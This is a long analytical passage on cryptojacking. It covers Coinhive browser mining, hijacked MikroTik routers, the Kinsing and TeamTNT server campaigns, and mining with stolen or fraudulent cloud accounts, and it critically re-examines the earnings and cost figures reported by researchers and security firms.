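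Press reports and the published paper give different dollar values for the same coins. The Next Web's *Browser mining is generating over $250K worth of cryptocurrency every month* (2018) relied on an early version of the study, which valued one XMR at $200. The price had fallen to $120 by the final version, which lowered the monthly figure to about $150,000. Coinhive kept 30 percent of the coins, roughly 380 XMR a month, and its customers shared the other 890.

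Coinhive also ran a link shortener that made people mine for a moment before it sent them to the page they wanted. Rüth and colleagues found 1.7 million of these links in February 2018. One user had created a third of them, and ten users had created about 85 percent. The Next Web reported from these figures that most of the money went to ten people, but the study doesn't show this, because the researchers had no record of how often anyone clicked on the links or what each user earned.

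The links can't have paid much per click. Most required 1,024 attempts or fewer, which took a laptop under a minute. At the difficulty and price in the study, a link that required 1,024 attempts earned its creator about $0.000007 per completed click, or about a dollar per 140,000 clicks. Several hundred links required so many attempts that a laptop would have needed billions of years to open them.

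### Millions of short visits

To find out what individual sites earned, Musch and colleagues visited the front pages of the million most popular websites in 2018 and measured how much each page used the processor. They retested 4,627 suspicious sites for 30 seconds and counted a site as mining if a single function used at least 10 percent of the processor's time. By this measure, 1,939 sites were mining, or about 1 in 500 of those visited. Another 567 contained mining code that did not run during the test.

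Other crawls produced lower numbers. Rüth and colleagues found 737 mining sites in nearly the same list in May 2018, but they searched for about 160 known versions of WebAssembly code and would have missed a miner that used anything else. Bijmans and colleagues later crawled 49 million domains, a random fifth of the internet, and found mining on only about 1 in 9,400.

| Crawl | Websites checked | Found mining | Share |
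|---|---|---|---|
| Rüth and colleagues | most popular million | 737 | 0.08% |
| Musch and colleagues | most popular million | 1,939 | 0.19% |
| Bijmans and colleagues | random 49 million | 5,190 | 0.011% |

Mining was more common on popular sites because a site with few visitors earned almost nothing from it. Musch and colleagues combined traffic statistics with an assumed 80 H/s per visitor and estimated that the average mining site made $5.80 a day, with a range from a few cents to $340. The estimates use a price of $225 per XMR and assume that every visitor's computer mined at full speed for the whole visit.

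The average site had about 25,000 visits a day, and the average visit lasted around three minutes. A site's earnings depended as much on how long visitors stayed as on how many came. One site with 200,000 daily visitors who stayed for 13 minutes earned slightly more than india.com, which had 1.3 million who stayed for a minute and a half.

The same data provide a check on Coinhive's size. Visitors spent an average of 1,550 hours a day on each mining site, or about 3 million hours across the 1,939 sites. This is equivalent to 125,000 computers mining around the clock, which is within the range of 58,000 to 292,000 that Rüth and colleagues estimated from the ledger. The comparison is only approximate because the crawl included Coinhive's competitors and left out less popular sites.

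At three minutes a visit, it takes 480 visits a day to equal one computer mining around the clock. Coinhive's customers would therefore have needed 28 million to 140 million visits a day to match a botnet of 58,000 to 292,000 always-on machines.

Shorter visits were worth even less. Eskandari and colleagues obtained three months of records from a company that ran Coinhive on more than 11,000 parked domains, which are registered web addresses with no real site. The pages had 105,580 visits that averaged 24 seconds each, for a total of about 700 hours of mining, or 29 days on one computer. The company earned 0.024 XMR, or $7.69.

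Mining can use such short periods because each attempt is independent and a browser can report its work every few seconds. A job that needed an uninterrupted hour would rarely finish on these machines, and one that began with a large download might spend most of the visit downloading.

In exchange, the person collecting the coins avoided most of a botnet operator's troubles, because there was no infection for a computer's owner to clean up or a rival gang to take over. The difficulty was attracting enough visitors, and the easiest way to get them was to hijack something they already used.

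### Hijacked routers

In the summer of 2018, attackers began to insert mining scripts into other people's web traffic through a flaw in MikroTik routers. MikroTik had published a fix on 23 April, the day the flaw came to light, but many owners never installed it. A hijacked router added a miner to unencrypted web pages on their way to the user, so its users could end up mining on sites that had nothing to do with the attack. Both households and internet providers used these routers. The security researcher Simon Kenin told SecurityWeek that each one served at least tens of users a day, and perhaps hundreds.

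Bijmans (2019) followed the campaign from July 2018 to April 2019 in the master's thesis *Inadvertently Making Cybercriminals Rich*, which has almost the same title as the joint paper on websites. The hijacked routers showed their altered page, including the site key, to anyone on the internet who connected to them, so Bijmans could use twice-weekly scans of the whole internet to see which routers were mining and for whom.

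Over the ten months, 1.45 million router addresses carried a miner. The number at any one time peaked at 460,618 on 19 December 2018. Bijmans compared the first figure with the estimated 2 million MikroTik routers worldwide and concluded that thieves had hijacked about 70 percent of them. That is probably too high, because a router that changed address could be counted more than once, which inflates a ten-month count much more than the December peak. However, the scans would have missed any miner whose code the thieves had disguised well enough.

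Half the infections were gone within 18 days, while 30 percent lasted more than 50. The thieves kept their numbers of infected routers steady by adding new ones and by taking them from each other. During the study, 55 percent of the routers carried more than one site key. Bijmans counted 140 keys, but about 40 behaved so similarly that they probably belonged to one operator. Another key was on 167,000 routers at once.

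Many of the thieves started with Coinhive and then switched to services with lower fees, such as Omine, which took 2 percent, and CoinImp, which advertised no fee. New infections almost stopped in December 2018, after Monero's price had fallen by 60 percent in a month. At the end of January 2019, the number of mining routers dropped from 440,000 to 68,000 in three days. Bijmans found no explanation, although one hacker had earlier claimed to have repaired 100,000 routers without being asked. By May, according to Malwarebytes' *Cryptojacking in the post-Coinhive era* (2019), only several hundred routers were still mining.

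The thieves' earnings are much less certain. Bijmans estimated that the ten most lucrative site keys together made over $1 million a month between August and December 2018, including $187,000 for the top one. There were no payout records, so Bijmans used a sample of connection records from a large network operator and counted each unencrypted web connection through a hijacked router as six seconds of mining at 25 H/s. Six seconds seemed very cautious, because visits to popular websites last nearly five minutes on average.

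The result still looks much too high. At the average price of $92, a million dollars a month is about 11,300 XMR, or about 14 percent of all the Monero issued in that period. At least four of the ten keys were Coinhive accounts. Together those four would have earned about 5,800 XMR a month, but all of Coinhive earned 1,215 XMR in July.

One likely reason is that a connection isn't a page view. A browser often opens several connections to load one page, and many other programs open them too. Also, some of the thieves stopped putting the miner in every page, but the traffic estimate still counts all pages. Trend Micro's *Over 200,000 MikroTik Routers Compromised in Cryptojacking Campaign* reports that the slow performance and extra traffic drew the attention of internet providers and researchers, and that the operators then limited the script to the router's error pages. A total of one or two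 hundred thousand dollars a month would fit Coinhive's known size better, though without payout records that is a guess.

The number of routers is better established than the money, and it is enough to show how far this method could reach. *Measuring Cybercrime* (Bijmans, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that revisits both studies, describes router mining as much larger and more organised than any mining through websites.

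### How visitors and browser makers responded

Visitors mostly noticed Coinhive because their computers slowed down or their fans became loud. By default, the script used the whole processor, and the first complaints in September 2017 were about pages that did this. Many site owners then limited how much of the processor it used. Eskandari and colleagues reported that most of the scripts found in the early months took about 25 percent. In 2018 Musch and colleagues found that the most common range was 50 to 70 percent. About 5 percent of sites still tried to use more cores than the computer had.

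Ad blockers began blocking Coinhive one week after its launch, and the number of websites adopting it grew more slowly after that. Antivirus companies soon treated the script as unwanted software. The Opera browser added a built-in list of mining addresses in January 2018. Developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, discussed slowing scripts that used too much processor time or warning the user about them. They had trouble deciding where to set the limit because games and other legitimate pages can also keep a processor busy.

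Blocklists of known mining addresses were easy to evade. A site owner could host a copy of the script under another name, or use a service that kept changing its address. Rüth and colleagues tested the popular NoCoin list on the mining sites they had found among the top million and found that it missed 82 percent. It also flagged hundreds of sites with no WebAssembly miner, partly because it included a gaming advertisement network. Musch and colleagues tested three lists, the best of which matched 1,402 of their 2,506 sites, including those with inactive code.

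Venskutonis, Hao and Collison (2018), in *On legitimate mining of cryptocurrency in the browser*, tested whether people would accept mining if websites asked them. They built a blog that 107 volunteers could read only after choosing between advertisements and mining. Mining was chosen by 23 of them, or 21.5 percent. Among phone users, 4 out of 27 chose it. Those who preferred advertisements were mainly worried about performance or were more used to ads, and phone users also worried about the battery. Hardly anyone objected to cryptocurrency itself, though none of the self-described cryptocurrency experts chose mining.

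Of the 84 volunteers who had picked advertisements, 51 said they would switch to mining if they could keep half the coins. Those who mined could see and adjust how much of their processor the page used, and they raised it only when it had started low. The median visit was six times as long with mining as with advertisements, but the volunteers had chosen between the two themselves, and some may have stayed because mining was new to them.

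The larger obstacle was low income. Venskutonis and colleagues calculated that advertisements would have earned 46 times as much as mining. To match that, each visitor would have had to stay for nearly two hours or use a computer capable of 2,700 H/s, which no consumer machine could reach at the time. Papadopoulos and colleagues, whose results Bijmans and colleagues summarise, found a smaller gap. They concluded that advertisements earned over five times as much, and that mining would earn more only if visitors stayed longer than 5.3 minutes. Few sites could count on visits that long, and any other open pages that were mining would have competed for the same processor.

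### Closure and what is left

Coinhive closed in March 2019. Bijmans attributes this to the fall in Monero's price, and the figures support that. Coinhive kept roughly 380 XMR in four weeks of spring 2018. Those coins would have been worth about $150,000 at the start of that year, when the price peaked at $400, but only $35,000 at the average price of late 2018. Some of the heaviest users had moved to competitors with lower fees, and Monero's algorithm change of March 2019 would also have forced Coinhive to update its miner.

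Most sites did not replace Coinhive's script. Many had stopped mining before Coinhive closed. Only 15 percent of the mining sites that earlier studies had identified in February and March 2018 were still active a year later. Malwarebytes found a few other services in use in May 2019, including CoinImp on file-sharing sites. After Monero switched to RandomX that November, anyone still mining in browsers had to turn to smaller coins with easier algorithms.

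Recent studies still find some browser mining. In *Performance analysis of common browser extensions for cryptojacking detection*, Tanana (2025) checked 3,986 addresses of mining sites from two public lists. Only 553 still responded, and 373 of those were still mining, according to a detection program that Tanana had helped to develop. These counts are weak evidence of how common browser mining is today, because the lists would not include new sites that nobody had reported.

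Tanana then tested five browser extensions on the 373 sites. The best one, minerBlock, blocked 101, or 27 percent. Two blocked none, including AdGuard, which had by far the most users of the five. The test may be unfair to some extensions because it checked whether the page loaded or a warning appeared. An extension that removed the miner without a warning and let the rest of the page load could have counted as a failure.

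*Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (Sermchaiwong, 2025) describes browser mining as still prevalent, based on earlier studies. It adds that such mining is profitable only on a large scale and that a few services supply most of the scripts. *STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrime, cites a survey in which over half the websites examined still hosted mining scripts, including Coinhive's. But Coinhive's servers have been gone since 2019, so a page with its original script can no longer mine through them. Counting scripts therefore overstates how much mining still goes on.

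Thieves now have more to gain from servers and cloud machines than from browsers. Sermchaiwong considers servers and data centres more exposed to cryptojacking than browsers, and *CryptoGuard* (2025), a study of mining on Linux cloud machines, rates cloud mining a greater threat than browser mining because thieves can reach more computing power there.

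## Kinsing and TeamTNT: mining on badly secured servers

Servers run day and night, whereas a web page can mine only while somebody has it open, and an office computer often stops when its owner goes home. From late 2019, Kinsing and TeamTNT came up repeatedly in reports about mining on servers. Kinsing is malware, and also the usual name for the unidentified group that runs it. TeamTNT is a group, or possibly one person, that often announced its campaigns on Twitter. Security companies have counted attacks by both many times, but there is little evidence of what either earned, and almost none for Kinsing. The evidence for TeamTNT is mainly one campaign's hash rate and the contents of ten wallets, which the security company Sysdig used to calculate that TeamTNT made $1 for every $53 it cost its victims.

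### Why thieves wanted servers

A server stays on all night and usually has more processor cores than an office computer, and nobody sits in front of it to hear the fan or notice that it has become slow. Much of its capacity may also be idle. Trend Micro's *Probing the Activities of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Groups* describes a test in which XMRig, the open-source mining program that most recent campaigns install, raised a cloud machine's processor use from an average of 13 percent to 100 percent.

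Most cloud servers have no graphics card, which limits what a thief can mine on them. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) reports that Monero was the most valuable privacy coin for ordinary processors. Monero's switch to RandomX in November 2019 suited servers well. Kinsing and TeamTNT both appeared at about that time, though this may be a coincidence.

Many of the servers that Kinsing and TeamTNT attacked were running containers. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs and run in its own closed-off space on a machine. Several containers can share one server and its processor. Docker is a widely used program for running containers, and Kubernetes manages them across a group of machines, called a cluster. Administrators control both over a network. If they leave that control channel open to the internet without a password, a stranger can start a container as easily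 as an administrator can. Lang points out that this doesn't require exploiting a software flaw.

Clusters are more valuable targets than single servers because breaking into one can give a thief several machines at once. Other thieves get people to install the miner themselves. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) counted 608 container packages containing mining programs on Docker Hub, a public library of containers. Many of the malicious packages there looked like well-known legitimate software.

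The supply of open servers changes quickly. Trend Micro found 7,276 exposed Docker control channels in September 2020 and only 836 a year later. The number of exposed Kubernetes channels rose in the same months and reached 161,993. Thieves probably couldn't use most of those, since a channel can be visible from the internet and still require a password.

### Kinsing from 2019 to 2026

Kinsing, also known as H2Miner, has been active since 2019. Aqua Security's *Threat Alert* describes Kinsing's early 2020 campaign against open Docker channels. Once on a server, the malware turned off security features, removed other miners and started its own. It then used the login keys stored on that server to try to log in to every other server it had a record of.

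The group soon attacked much more than Docker. By May 2024 its targets included more than 75 applications, according to Aqua Security's *Aqua Nautilus Reveals Millions of Potential Kinsing Attacks Daily* (2024), and it often exploited new flaws soon after they were discovered. It also tried older ones. Antoniuk's *Cryptomining group Kinsing expands operations to Russia, researchers warn* summarises an August 2025 report by the Russian security company F6 on a wave of attacks on Russian companies that began that April. The attackers tried to exploit a flaw in a web software testing tool that its developers had fixed in 2017. Most of Kinsing's earlier attacks had been in North America, Western Europe and Asia, and F6 had not seen it active in Russia on this scale before. F6 didn't name the companies or say how much the attackers had mined.

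*Old Miner, New Tricks* (Pradhan, 2025) described a group of rented servers used for Monero mining that same summer. The malware on them matched H2Miner samples from 2020 but had updated settings, and the operation now covered Windows as well as Linux and containers.

Kinsing was still active in 2026. *The Return of the Kinsing*, by Baines, describes attacks that the security company VulnCheck recorded on its decoy machines from 12 March that year. The attacks came from an address VulnCheck had not seen before and used three software flaws, one of them first catalogued in 2025. The malware was the same as in earlier campaigns.

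### Thousands of attacks, no known income

Counts of Kinsing's attacks vary widely, even when they come from one company. In early 2020 Aqua Security reported thousands of attempts almost every day. But SoS-VO's *Attacks Against Container Infrastructures Increasing, Including Supply Chain Attack*, a summary of a later Aqua report, gives an average of only 77 attacks a day on the company's decoys in the first half of that year, up from 12.6 in the second half of 2019 and rising to 97.3 in the second half of 2020. More than 90 percent of the attacks were for mining, and most were Kinsing's. The daily thousands and these averages can't be counts of the same thing. Perhaps the thousands include every repeated connection.

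The 2024 report has a similar gap. Aqua's decoys were receiving an average of eight Kinsing attacks a day, ranging from three to fifty, yet Aqua Security wrote of potentially millions a day worldwide. Aqua extrapolated the larger figure using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. If thieves attack every exposed server as often as they attack Aqua's decoys, 125,000 servers would receive a million attacks a day. As with any decoy count, though, repeated attacks on one server give thieves one host at most.

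Trend Micro tried to measure activity by the signals that hijacked machines send to their command servers. From January to August 2021, Kinsing and a rival called 8220 were the most active of the groups it compared, with at least 1,000 signals a month. Aqua Security had found that a Kinsing host contacts its command server every few seconds, so a single machine would send 1,000 signals within hours. Trend Micro must therefore have seen only a small part of the traffic or counted repeated signals only once, and in either case the figure doesn't show the size of the botnet.

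LevelBlue's *Honeypot Recon* found that three botnets, Kinsing, Mirai and Mozi, together made 95 percent of the attempts on its decoys over the web. This is good evidence that Kinsing searches persistently for victims, but none of these reports gives a hash rate or an income. One reason may be that the miner did not connect to a public pool. In 2020 Aqua observed it logging in to a separate server and receiving instructions there. That server was probably a proxy, in which case the wallet address never appeared on the victims' machines and researchers had no address to look up. The attack counts don't show whether Kinsing is one of the largest thieves of processor time or a fairly small one.

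### Fighting over the same machines

Even an accurate count of infections would overstate the computing power stolen, because several gangs often compete for the same server and, like Smominru's operators, remove each other's miners. Trend Micro charted a typical day on one cloud machine, during which control passed back and forth between Kinsing and 8220. If each gang's host count included that machine, adding the counts would count it twice, although only one miner was running at a time.

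Kinsing's early malware stopped rival mining programs, deleted their files and removed rival containers. TeamTNT, in turn, targeted Kinsing in one of the twelve campaigns from 2020 and early 2021 listed in Fiser and Oliveira's *Tracking the Activities of TeamTNT*. The paper calls this campaign "Kinsing Killer" because it searched victims' machines for traces of Kinsing and disabled them. Two other gangs, Rocke and Pacha, fought over servers for nearly two years.

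The gangs also copied one another. In a report on a group called WatchDog, Unit 42 (2021) writes that TeamTNT reportedly took its code for removing the security software of the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba from Kinsing. Rocke began with a copy of 8220's published code and shared up to 30 percent of its mining code with its enemy Pacha. Code is therefore weak evidence of who is behind an attack, and blaming the wrong gang leads directly to errors about how much each gang earned.

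In June 2021, Unit 42 attributed a campaign to TeamTNT, partly because a domain name contained a word that TeamTNT had often used. It later concluded that WatchDog was imitating TeamTNT. One of its arguments was that TeamTNT had never used any mining pool but MoneroOcean. But Unit 42 (2021) had itself reported that the miner in TeamTNT's Hildegard malware used a different pool, SupportXMR. The new attribution may still be right, since the campaign also used WatchDog's server and file locations.

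A researcher who assumes that a gang owns every Monero address in its malware could also credit it with coins that belong to somebody it was attacking. Seven of the WatchDog scripts contained a Monero address so that they could find and stop any miner paying it. They then started miners that paid two other addresses.

### TeamTNT's campaigns

Fiser and Oliveira found a possible first mention of TeamTNT in 2011, when someone hacked a German website and left the signature "HildeGard@TeamTNT". The group's mining campaigns began in late 2019 with attacks on servers running Redis, a database program meant to be reachable only from inside a trusted network. TeamTNT began targeting open Docker channels in 2020 and Kubernetes clusters in January 2021. A later campaign, Chimaera, targeted all of these and allegedly took over more than 10,000 machines.

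Nobody knows how many people were involved in TeamTNT. Fiser and Oliveira estimate at least twelve, based on a tweet in which TeamTNT complained about managing twelve programmers. Lang sees very little evidence of anyone besides a German speaker who goes by Hildegard. The tweet is poor evidence, because much of TeamTNT's Twitter output was jokes at researchers' expense. For example, when the Chilean researcher Germán Fernández posted screenshots of the group's mining control panel in November 2021, Hildegard offered him an account on the server to save him time.

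Towards the end of 2020, TeamTNT's malware also began to steal cloud credentials, the keys that let a customer's programs use a cloud account. The first version looked for Amazon keys in one place. Within months, TeamTNT was collecting keys for Google Cloud, Docker and several other services. At that time, its malware was running on a couple of hundred machines that customers rented from Amazon, according to Fiser and Oliveira. A key with broad enough permissions lets a thief rent new machines at the owner's expense. Lang believed TeamTNT wanted to do this, but described no case in which it did.

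On 6 November 2021, TeamTNT said goodbye on Twitter. Its worms kept spreading because every infected server continued to search for others. In early September 2022, Aqua's decoys recorded three new kinds of attack that used TeamTNT's tools and habits, and Aqua Security's *Threat Alert* (2022) concluded that the group was probably back. But Trend Micro's *TeamTNT Returns — Or Does It?* suggests that WatchDog may have been imitating TeamTNT again. A later advisory, Hive Pro's *TeamTNT Reboots with New Weaponry*, describes further attacks under the TeamTNT name on rented virtual servers running CentOS, a version of Linux.

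### A hash rate for Hildegard

The best direct measurement of TeamTNT's computing power comes from the Kubernetes campaign of January 2021, which Unit 42 named Hildegard. The campaign was mining at about 25,050 H/s, the output of four or five fast desktop computers of the time.

Unit 42 also found around 220 clients connected to one of the campaign's command servers, an average of about 114 H/s per client. A typical small server should manage 500 to 2,000 H/s. But the malware opened a connection from each container, and containers on the same machine share a processor. If each machine ran five or ten containers, there were only 20 to 40 machines, mining at a normal speed. Some clients may also not have been mining.

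Unit 42 found 11 XMR, worth about $1,500, in the campaign's wallet. Most of the campaign's servers had been online for only a month, and a month of mining at 25,050 H/s can't have produced that much. If we extend the 2018 figures, with issuance falling by roughly 4 percent a month, the network was issuing about 850 XMR a day in January 2021. Even if the whole network had been running at only one billion H/s, less than a fifth of its speed in October 2025, Hildegard would have earned 0.02 XMR a day and taken almost a year and a half to mine 11 XMR. So the wallet had probably served earlier campaigns, or the hash rate had been far higher before Unit 42 measured it.

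Unit 42 thought Hildegard was still under development and expected a larger attack to follow. Unit 42's figures therefore cover a period when TeamTNT was less active, and Chimaera was presumably much bigger.

### How Sysdig arrived at 53 to 1

Sysdig's researchers went through all the malware samples that they could link to TeamTNT and recovered ten Monero wallets. The wallets had received about 40 XMR, worth about $8,100 at the price of April 2022. The researchers also ran mining programs on many types of server rented from Amazon, and found that mining one XMR cost a median of about $11,000 in rent. Multiplying the two gives the other half of the headline, a cloud bill of $430,000. (Exactly 40 XMR would give $440,000, so the wallets must have held closer to 39.)

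The number of coins appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out:

**ratio = cost of renting enough processor time to mine one XMR ÷ price of one XMR**

Dividing $11,000 by a price of about $207 gives 53. The formula uses no data from TeamTNT, so the answer would be the same for anyone who mined Monero on those Amazon machines in April 2022, including a paying customer. Lang warns that Sysdig probably missed some wallets, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* repeats the warning. Counting those wallets would raise both totals, perhaps by a lot, but wouldn't affect the ratio.

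The things that do affect it are the price of the coin, the rent and the difficulty of mining:

| Assumptions | Cost of mining 1 XMR | Price of 1 XMR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig's figures | $11,000 | $207 | 53 |
| Monero's price in January 2021 | $11,000 | $136 | 81 |
| Price and block reward of January 2021 | $6,000 | $136 | 44 |
| Victims pay half of Amazon's list price | $5,500 | $207 | 27 |
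| Miner uses 70 percent of the processor | $15,700 | $207 | 76 |
| Sysdig found only a tenth of the coins | $11,000 | $207 | 53 |

The third row affects the $430,000 total most. TeamTNT mined many of its coins in 2020 and 2021, when each block paid more. The reward in January 2021 was about 1.8 times the reward in April 2022, so each coin took proportionally less computing to mine. If the network was also slower, each coin cost even less. Sysdig seems to have applied 2022 costs to all the coins, which probably overstates the total by a factor of about two.

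The 70 percent in the fifth row is the limit that Cisco Talos found in most of TeamTNT's mining scripts. A miner held to that level has to run on a machine for longer to produce the same amount of coin. It is debatable whether the owner should count the extra hours as a loss, since the other 30 percent is still available.

### Who paid the $430,000

The victims probably weren't billed this amount. Lang and Infosecurity Magazine both mention higher cloud bills, but a customer who rents an ordinary server by the hour pays the same whether it is idle or fully loaded, and most of the machines that TeamTNT took over were already running. The mining slowed these servers, and their owners may have lost some customers as a result. An owner with a server in the office paid extra only for electricity.

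There are exceptions. Some small cloud machines have a low basic price and cost more when the processor stays busy. Trend Micro's test machine was apparently one, because its cost rose from $20 to $130 a month once XMRig was running. (Trend Micro calls this an electricity cost, but its chart shows the processor credits cloud customers pay for.) Some customers also let their systems add servers automatically when the load goes up. And if TeamTNT did use stolen credentials to rent new machines, the account owners paid the full price.

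So the $430,000 is best read as the list price of the computing used to mine the coins. It would equal the victims' extra spending only if TeamTNT had done all its mining on new machines rented in the victims' names.

Sysdig sells security software for cloud servers and has an interest in reporting a large figure for damage. In the summary of its threat report, it puts the two amounts side by side under the heading "The Cost of Cryptojacking" and says that the mining cost victims more than $430,000. Its longer account is more careful and describes the tests, the date of the coin price and the missing wallets. The $11,000 per coin also looks plausible. At that rate, Trend Micro's $130-a-month machine would need seven years to mine one XMR, which is about what one would expect from a small server.

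The 40 XMR comes to 81 cents for each of Chimaera's 10,000 machines, and the $430,000 comes to $43 of computing per machine, or about ten days of Trend Micro's test machine at full load. These averages are rough, because the wallets cover more than one campaign and the figure of 10,000 is an allegation. They are also likely to be too low, because TeamTNT hid its wallet address behind a proxy in its later operations, when the botnet was largest, and Sysdig would have had the most trouble finding the wallets from that period.

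Even so, researchers can trace few coins to TeamTNT. From late 2019 until TeamTNT's farewell, the network issued roughly 700,000 XMR, and the coins Sysdig traced to the ten wallets equal about 0.006 percent of that. Smominru's share at the end of 2019 was about 0.3 percent, fifty times as large.

### What the ratio measures

The 53 to 1 ratio shows how badly rented processors suit mining. Mining attracts people who already own a computer or have cheap electricity, and more of them join whenever it becomes profitable for them, which raises the difficulty. Monero's price therefore tends to stay near what the lowest-cost miners spend to produce it. Cloud rent has to cover much more than electricity, including the hardware, the building, the staff and the cloud company's profit.

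The electricity is cheap. MiningBoard's *Monero (XMR) mining* puts the network's speed at 7.17 billion H/s in 2026, and Monero.how lists a reward of 0.6 XMR per block, so one XMR takes about 1.4 trillion attempts. The most efficient ordinary processor in SChernykh's tests made 318 attempts per joule. It would use about 1,250 kilowatt-hours, which comes to $125 at an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The rest of the computer would add to that, and most servers are less efficient. Even so, the $11,000 that Sysdig paid in rent is far higher, and a coin took less work in 2022 because the network was slower.

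The stolen computing could still be valuable for other purposes. Cloud customers pay the list price because running a shop's website or a company's database is worth at least that much to them. A thief with similar work to do could have saved up to $53 in rent for each dollar that TeamTNT earned by mining. The real saving would be smaller, because a hijacked server may slow down, disappear or be taken over by someone else during the day, and nobody would pay full price for a rented server that unreliable.

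In one of the attacks that Aqua Security recorded in September 2022, the thieves used hijacked servers to search for the private key behind a Bitcoin address instead of mining. Their program, which uses a method called Pollard's kangaroo, divides the search among many machines and collects their results, so like mining it can run on servers that hardly communicate with one another. Unlike a mining pool, it pays nothing for partial work. The method can succeed if the key is known to lie within a limited range, but a full-length Bitcoin key would take around 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any botnet could complete. Aqua reported no key found this way, and the other two attacks it saw that week installed the usual Monero miners.

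## Stolen and fraudulent cloud accounts

TeamTNT collected the keys to its victims' cloud accounts, though nobody has documented the group renting machines with them. Other thieves have used stolen accounts to rent machines on a large scale. Someone who controls a cloud account can order new machines within minutes and leave the owner with the bill, without having to find and infect thousands of badly secured computers. Some thieves open accounts under false names and never pay, so the provider bears the loss.

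A rented machine is also better for mining than a hijacked one because the thief can choose the hardware, including graphics processors, and doesn't have to share it with the owner's programs or a rival gang. But providers set quotas on how much an account can rent, and every hour of use increases the bill, which somebody will eventually read.

### What an account can rent

In July 2023 Microsoft described attacks on customers of Azure, its cloud service. Nearly all the stolen accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, so a password alone was enough to sign in. Once inside, a thief could use the customer's existing quota or ask for more. Asking was risky because Microsoft reviews increases, and some need a support ticket. Some thieves still obtained an increase up to a month before starting any machines. Those without permission to ask often used up the available quota in several regions.

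Thieves often rented graphics processors. These are poorly suited to Monero, but they mine some other currencies well. Microsoft compared the three Nvidia chips that thieves abused most, using a small currency that split from Ethereum when Ethereum gave up mining in September 2022. A T4 reached 25 million H/s, a V100 reached 90 million and an A100 reached 175 million. (These rates aren't comparable with Monero's.)

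One thief set up many machines with graphics processors in three hours, moving from region to region on several hijacked subscriptions. Microsoft says thieves have to work this fast to make a profit. The attacks it observed ran up more than $300,000 in charges, but Microsoft doesn't say whether that was one customer's bill or several, or how long the mining lasted.

### Three cases of account takeover

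In autumn 2024 Microsoft warned the US Agency for International Development (USAID) that someone had broken into one of its administrator accounts. FedScoop's *Even the US government can fall victim to cryptojacking* describes the attack, citing internal documents. The intruder guessed the password of an account in a test environment, used it to create a second account, and mined cryptocurrency with both, which cost the agency about $500,000. USAID began monitoring its cloud security alerts continuously only after the attack.

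FedScoop doesn't give the duration or the type of machine, so the same bill could come from very different fleets. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each A100, $500,000 buys about 167,000 chip-hours, or roughly 1,000 chips for a week, 230 for a month or 77 for three months.

On 2 November 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, detected a cryptomining campaign against many of its customers. It was still going on when The Hacker News (2025) reported it that December. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, the thief signed in with stolen credentials that carried nearly full administrative rights, checked the quotas, and had miners running within ten minutes.

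The thief then created 14 groups of machines, each set to start with 20 and grow to as many as 999, for a total of 280 machines at the start and 13,986 at the limit. The thief rented some groups at the normal price and others from spare capacity, which Amazon sells at a discount and can take back at short notice. Amazon sets separate quotas for the two types of capacity, so using both gave the thief more machines. When the groups could grow no further, the thief ordered individual machines to use up what remained of the quotas.

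The limit of 13,986 machines was only a setting, and the quotas determined how many actually started. The quotas also protected the customers from much larger bills. At an assumed 60 cents an hour for a 16-core machine, 280 machines cost about $4,000 a day, while 13,986 would cost about $200,000. The thief also made the machines harder to delete, which could interfere with automatic clean-up and prolong the mining.

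AWS did not publish the customers' bills or the thief's earnings. It reported that the container package carrying the miner was downloaded more than 100,000 times before it disappeared from Docker Hub. The download count is a poor measure of the number of victims, because each new container may download the package again. In some attacks the thief created over 50 container clusters. If each cluster ran ten containers, one such attack would produce about 500 downloads, and 200 attacks would produce 100,000.

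The third case lasted much longer and involved many more accounts. On 9 January 2024 Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old in Mykolaiv on suspicion of mining more than $2 million in cryptocurrency, according to a Europol statement that IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted. The Record's *Ukrainian arrested for infecting US cloud provider with cryptomining malware* adds that the suspect allegedly began in 2021 by guessing the passwords of 1,500 accounts at a subsidiary of one of the world's largest e-commerce companies. The affected cloud provider took its information about the hijacked accounts to Europol in January 2023.

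The police said the suspect had used more than a million virtual computers. The figure probably includes every machine started over about two years, because a program can continually delete and replace rented machines. It works out to about 670 machines per account and two dollars in cryptocurrency per machine. If the average machine ran for a week, about 10,000 would have been running at any one time.

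### Charles Parks and the unpaid bills

Charles Parks, a would-be cryptocurrency influencer from Omaha, Nebraska, opened his own cloud accounts instead of stealing other people's. From January to August 2021 he registered with two cloud providers under various names and companies, and used more than $3.5 million worth of computing without paying for it. He used it to mine nearly $1 million in Ether, Litecoin and Monero, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. The indictment describes tens of thousands of rented machines with graphics processors. DCD, a data-centre news site, concluded from the indictment's descriptions that the provider that lost $2.5 million was probably Amazon and the one that lost more than $969,000 was probably Microsoft.

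Parks got more computing by posing as a promising customer. He falsely told one provider that he was building an online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at the same time. The providers approved higher levels of service and let him defer payment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). When they asked about odd usage and growing debts, he made excuses.

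Prosecutors said Parks had five accounts at one provider and twice started using a new one within a day of a suspension for nonpayment and fraud, The Record reported. If he used the five accounts one after another for the full eight months, they lasted about seven weeks each on average. They would probably not have lasted as long without the deferred billing. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison in August 2025.

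Free trials allow the same fraud on a smaller scale. Providers give new customers some free use, and a thief can collect it repeatedly by opening many accounts. At an assumed $200 of credit per account, matching Parks's $3.5 million would take 17,500 accounts. Microsoft also suggests that providers can detect trial abuse more easily than mining in a hijacked account, where the thief uses a real customer's identity.

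### What the thieves earned

| Case | Duration | Machines | Cost of the computing | Coins mined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure customers, reported in 2023 | unknown | unknown | over $300,000 | unknown |
| USAID, 2024 | unknown | unknown | about $500,000 | unknown |
| Amazon customers, from November 2025 | over a month, across many accounts | 280 requested at the start, in 14 groups | unknown | unknown |
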